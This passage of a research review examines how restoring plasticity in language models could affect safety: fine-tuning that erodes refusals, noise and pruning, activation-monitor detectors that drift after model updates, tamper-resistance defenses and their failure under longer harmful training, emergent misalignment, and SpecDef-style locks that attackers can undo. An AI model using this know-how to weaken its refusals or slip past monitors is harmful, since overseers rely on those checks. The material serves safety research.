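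Complete replacement may not even be desirable. The documents that worked best for Tice and colleagues often describe an AI that considers a bad action and rejects it. Using these documents worked better than removing discussion of AI from the training data. Sam and colleagues found that models trained only on safe text were the least safe. Training may therefore work better by changing how a model uses its understanding of flattery or blackmail than by removing that understanding.

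When value training begins in pretraining, tests of how easily it can be reversed have given mixed results. SafeLM, the model from *Safety Pretraining*, stayed safer than its students when Shang and colleagues mixed unsafe answers into its later training. But when Li and colleagues fine-tuned it mainly on harmful answers, it complied with more than 75% of harmful requests. Tice and colleagues found that their documents did not protect a model from becoming broadly misaligned after training on narrowly harmful data.

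Nobody appears to have run a comparable relearning test on models trained on reasons. An experimenter could train one copy of a model on dilemmas like those in the test and another on advice, until both had the same low rate of misaligned actions. Both copies would then train on a few examples of an AI giving in to temptation. If the copy trained on advice took longer to return to misaligned actions, reasons would have made the change harder to reverse as well as broader. The experimenter could then repeat the experiment, applying a method such as FIRE before the value training, to see whether restoring plasticity adds to the effect of better data.

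## Safety risks of a more plastic model

Applying a method such as FIRE to a deployed model would change weights that its safeguards depend on. These safeguards include refusals of dangerous requests and, in some systems, detectors that read the model's activations. The effect of restoring plasticity on either is unknown, but researchers have measured the effects of much smaller changes.

### Harmless training that weakens refusals

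Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Routing Breaks*, fine-tuned two open chat models on 100 ordinary instructions unrelated to safety. They did the same with copies first trained on 256 or about 10,000 extra refusals. The table shows how often each model complied with harmful requests, and its MMLU score, before and after fine-tuning on the ordinary instructions.

| Model | Complied before | Complied after | MMLU before | MMLU after |
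|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 6% | 75% | 69% | 55% |
| Llama, 256 extra refusals | 0% | 86% | 66% | 52% |
| Llama, 10,000 extra refusals | 0% | 60% | 63% | 47% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 7% | 64% | 74% | 70% |
| Qwen, 256 extra refusals | 0% | 72% | 74% | 71% |
| Qwen, 10,000 extra refusals | 0% | 68% | 74% | 69% |

Each run took only 25 updates. The runs also lowered Llama's MMLU score by 14 to 16 points, so part of its lost safety may reflect general damage. Qwen's score fell by only 3 to 5 points, but it still became very unsafe.

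When Guo and colleagues fine-tuned Llama models on the 100 examples whose gradients conflicted least with safety, the models still complied with 53% to 71% of harmful requests. This fits the theory from Springer and colleagues that fine-tuning can turn toward safety-sensitive directions even if its first steps avoid them. Training only a low-rank adapter kept the compliance rate on Llama between 2% and 25% after 100 examples, but the rate reached 31% to 59% after 5,000.

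Guo and colleagues think the harmless training left the model's recognition of harmful requests intact but broke the link from recognition to refusal. When they decoded the damaged model's intermediate activations into token scores, the scores for refusal words still rose from layer to layer, but the scores for compliance words rose more. Copying the final layer's activation from the safe model into the damaged one restored 97% of the preference for refusing. This second result is weak evidence because the final activation almost completely determines the next token, so copying it would restore refusal wherever in the network the damage had occurred.

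The speed of recovery is better evidence. Ten safety examples brought compliance back to 0% after the short runs, and 50 were enough after 5,000 harmless examples. General ability did not recover similarly. One Llama model's MMLU score fell from 66% to 31% after 5,000 examples, and the safety examples that restored its refusals raised it by only 2 points.

### Noise, pruning and resets

In *Aligned but Fragile*, Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026) ran the closest test to the noise step in shrink-and-perturb. They added random noise to all the weights of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, or rounded them to 4 bits to save memory, and counted harmful responses with a separate classifier.

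| Change to the weights | Harmful responses | Average on 11 ability tests |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8% | 68% |
| Weak noise | 11% | 65% |
| Strong noise | 22% | 60% |
| Rounding to 4 bits | 18% | 65% |

Weak noise and rounding reduced ability by about the same amount, but rounding harmed safety much more than noise did. A developer therefore can't use ability scores to judge how much safety a weight change has removed.

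Pruning, which removes part of a network, also tends to weaken refusals. *Alignment-Constrained Dynamic Pruning for LLMs* (2025) reports that Llama-2-7B-Chat failed to refuse 35% of the time after ordinary pruning at a 30% ratio, compared with 22% when the method protected circuits involved in safety.

*What Breaks and What Comes Back* (2026) removed whole layers from several small models, and their refusal rates on unsafe prompts fell from 66–97% to 29–51%. The study then retrained the pruned models and found that, as with UNDO, the retraining data largely determined which behaviors came back. The original Qwen model had refused 97% of unsafe prompts and 51% of harmless ones. Retraining on data that included safety examples brought back both behaviors. Without safety examples, the retrained model refused 50% of unsafe prompts and 6% of harmless ones.

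Pruning can also improve safety if it removes the right weights. In *Pruning Unsafe Tickets* (2026), selective pruning raised a model's refusal rate on one set of harmful prompts from 56% to 93%. But a global shrink or reset doesn't select weights by their effect on safety, so it would probably act more like noise or ordinary pruning.

If so, a reset would weaken a finished model's refusals, perhaps by more than its ability scores suggest. A reset toward the base model would also directly remove part of the safety training, which the developer would have to repeat before retesting refusals, needless refusals, honesty, and behavior during long tasks with tools. Applying the restoration to a base model avoids most of this loss, because the base model has had no safety training yet. However, the developer must then do all of post-training afterward, which makes this option much more expensive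 for a model already in use.

### Detectors that read activations

A detector can fail even if the model's behavior stays the same, because the detector depends on where the model represents a concept. Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, trained simple probes on two open chat models, then tested the probes without retraining them after routine updates to the models. Each probe's score was the probability that it would rank a prompt it should flag above one it should not. Rounding the weights lowered this score by 0.05 or more in 1% to 3% of cases, while fine-tuning with low-rank adapters did so in 43% to 54%.

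Duan retrained the probes on the updated models and recovered most of the lost accuracy, so fine-tuning had moved the relevant directions without erasing them. An easier repair, which uses unlabeled text to map the new activations onto the old ones, worked in all 111 cases that needed it.

A detector can still rank prompts well after a model update but no longer work as intended. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, set thresholds so that detectors flagged 1% of harmless prompts, then replaced the models with publicly released updates. In the worst case, the detector flagged 15% of harmless prompts, although the ranking score never changed by more than 0.006. In one of the 18 comparisons, the detector instead became too permissive.

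For example, suppose the scores of harmless prompts follow a bell curve, and 1% of them exceed the threshold, which is 2.33 standard deviations above the average. If an update raises every prompt's score by 1.3 standard deviations, 15% of harmless prompts will exceed the threshold, even though harmful prompts still rank above harmless ones just as often. In the first phase of Shire and Kim's study, setting a new threshold on stored harmless prompts corrected the share of harmless prompts above the threshold in all nine cases.

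FIRE or a global shrink would probably move activations further than a small adapter does. Afterward, a developer would need to check each detector's rankings as well as its threshold, and retrain the detector if a simple mapping did not work. A student trained from random weights may not represent harmfulness along the same directions as its teacher, so it would probably need new detectors.

### Resistance to harmful fine-tuning

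Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can train it further, and some will train it to be harmful. Researchers have tried to make such models resist harmful training while remaining plastic enough for other kinds.

*A Few Steps Further* (Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues, 2026) surveyed fifteen of these defenses. Some try to prevent the model from learning harmful behavior, while others let it learn but try to make its general ability collapse in the process. The study tested six of the defenses on four open models, continuing the harmful training for longer than the original tests usually had. All 72 defended runs left the model more harmful than it was at release, by an average of 0.37 on a scale from 0 to 1. In the most aggressive runs on Llama-3.1, the defended models ended at 0.515 to 0.527, compared with 0.528 for the undefended one.

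One defense kept harmfulness below 0.07 on the Zephyr model, but the defended model's ability score was 43% before the attack, compared with 66% without the defense. Zloczower and colleagues argue that each defense works only near the released weights or only against a short simulated attack, and that longer training moves the model beyond that protection.

Earlier claims of tamper resistance are hard to compare because the studies used different attacks and measures. *TamperBench* (2026) applies a common set of tests to 21 open models.

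Removing dangerous material before pretraining has held up better than defenses applied to finished models. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) reports that models trained without certain biological information withstood more adversarial fine-tuning than earlier studies had tried. In *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (Rosati, Zeng and colleagues, 2026), such a model took about 126 steps to reach a target score on dangerous knowledge, while nine defenses applied to finished models lasted 20 to 66 steps. This comparison is rough because the models differed in other ways. Both studies also concern knowledge, which is easier to filter out of training data than flattery.

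Removing the weights a model uses to generate harmful text can also make its safety more durable. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) pruned these weights, then fine-tuned the models on harmless instructions. Compared with unpruned models after the same training, harmfulness was 88% lower in an 8-billion-parameter Llama, 59% lower in a 14-billion-parameter Qwen, and 32% lower in a 32-billion-parameter Qwen. The benefit was smaller in the larger models, which is a concern for models larger still, though three models are too few to establish a trend.

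*Addition by Subtraction* (2026) suggests that less targeted damage may not help. Its method gradually removes neurons important to safety during safety training, apparently so that the model can't rely on a few of them. When no neurons were removed, a later attack succeeded 52% of the time. Removing the same number of neurons at random lowered this only to 50%. UNDO's untargeted damage did make abilities harder to relearn, but it was much more extensive.

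None of these studies measured whether greater plasticity makes good values easier to remove. Han and colleagues come closest, since they varied plasticity and included a safety task, but they did not train the safety-tuned models on harmful data afterward. They also compared scores on five general tests before and after fine-tuning, and the more plastic models sometimes kept less of their earlier ability.

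A restoration step could make frankness more or less durable. How quickly a model relearns flattery depends on how much of the old computation remains and on how fast the network learns. Restoration would speed up learning in general, so it would make frankness more durable only if it also led value training to remove enough of the old computation to outweigh the faster learning.

### Narrow training with broad effects

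A small amount of later training can change a model's behavior well beyond the subject of that training. In 2025, Betley and colleagues found that models fine-tuned to write insecure code also gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions, an effect they called emergent misalignment. According to *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), the effect largely disappeared when the training data presented the same code as material for a security course. The models had apparently learned from the intent the examples implied.

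That paper traces the effect to a few directions in the model's activations. These directions existed before fine-tuning, and four unrelated kinds of narrow training shared them. Blocking them during fine-tuning reduced broad misalignment from 27.7% to zero. Adding them to a model with no harmful fine-tuning produced misaligned answers up to 45.4% of the time.

Not every model reacts this way. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) reproduced the effect in GPT-4o but found it consistently in only 2 of 12 open models, and larger models were more susceptible. The effect appeared late, after the model had nearly finished learning the narrow task, so stopping early often prevented it. However, *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) tried several learning schedules and found that, among runs with similar training loss, none clearly gave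 better broad alignment.

These rates also depend on how they are measured. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) distinguishes emergent misalignment from a simple loss of refusals, and notes that rescoring the same answers with a different judge or threshold can substantially change the result. It treats the reason for the broad spread as an open question.

Narrow training needs little plasticity if it mainly activates a persona the model already has, so a rigid model would be vulnerable too. A more plastic model might learn the narrow task sooner, and so need less training before misalignment spreads beyond it. Resetting weights could damage the harmful persona, but retraining on ordinary text to repair the model would probably rebuild it, along with any tendency to flatter.

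### Deep but mistaken values

A deep change is an advantage when the trained value is good, but it could make a bad value spread further and harder to correct. Suppose the frank story reviews in the training data were harsher than the developer realized. A model with shallow training might be harsh only about short stories, and a few dozen kinder reviews could fix it. If the training went deep, the model might also discourage a chemistry student who asks for help, and kinder story reviews might change little.

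One benefit of shallow training's fragility is that bad behavior is also easy to replace, as Huang and colleagues showed with models trained on bad advice.

Let q be the probability that the training instills a seriously mistaken value, B the benefit of making a good value durable, and C the extra cost of making a mistaken one durable. Depth is worth having if

(1 − q)B > qC

If C is 20 times B, q has to be below about 5%. Nobody can reliably estimate these quantities for a real model, but the inequality shows why developers should test values in many unfamiliar situations before trying to make them permanent.

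A developer can lower C by keeping earlier checkpoints. If a mistake is found, the developer can restart from a checkpoint saved before the value training, so even a deep change need not be permanent. Restarting is expensive if the value training began in pretraining, and it does not fix copies that other people have already downloaded. It also depends on someone noticing the mistake. A deep mistake may be easier to notice because it affects more situations, unless the people who write the tests share the mistaken view.

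### Raising plasticity for one stage

A developer might want high plasticity during value training and low plasticity afterward. Raising plasticity for training resembles existing practice with FIRE and Rejuvenation, but much less is known about how to lower it again. Rofin and colleagues' results suggest that one seemingly natural choice, finishing with a low learning rate, can leave the weights easier to disturb.

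Rosati and colleagues offer a more direct method, which leaves a finished model's outputs unchanged but locks it against further training. For example, the developer can replace a single weight of 2 with two weights in sequence, 2,000 and 0.001, whose product is still 2. Raising the second weight by 0.001 then doubles the output. Training steps of ordinary size therefore overshoot badly, and steps small enough to be stable are too small for the model to learn anything.

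The method, SpecDef, does this to the largest singular values of a few layers and adds layers to compensate. Scores on standard tests changed by about one point at most. At strong settings, models broke down when trained on harmful material. Weaker settings sometimes made harmful training faster, so a developer who chose too weak a setting could make the model less safe.

Rosati and colleagues also prove that a knowledgeable attacker can undo any lock of this kind with effort that grows only linearly with model size. They conclude that the method is better suited to preventing accidental misuse than to stopping a determined attacker.

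The lock also hinders good training. Someone who downloads a locked model and finds that it flatters people, or is needlessly harsh, will have trouble correcting it. The developer can avoid this problem by keeping an unlocked copy, correcting that copy and releasing a new version.

Apparently no one has restored a model's plasticity, trained its values and then locked it. An experimenter who did so would need to run the relearning test before applying the lock, because a locked model would be slow to relearn flattery even if all the old computation were still there.
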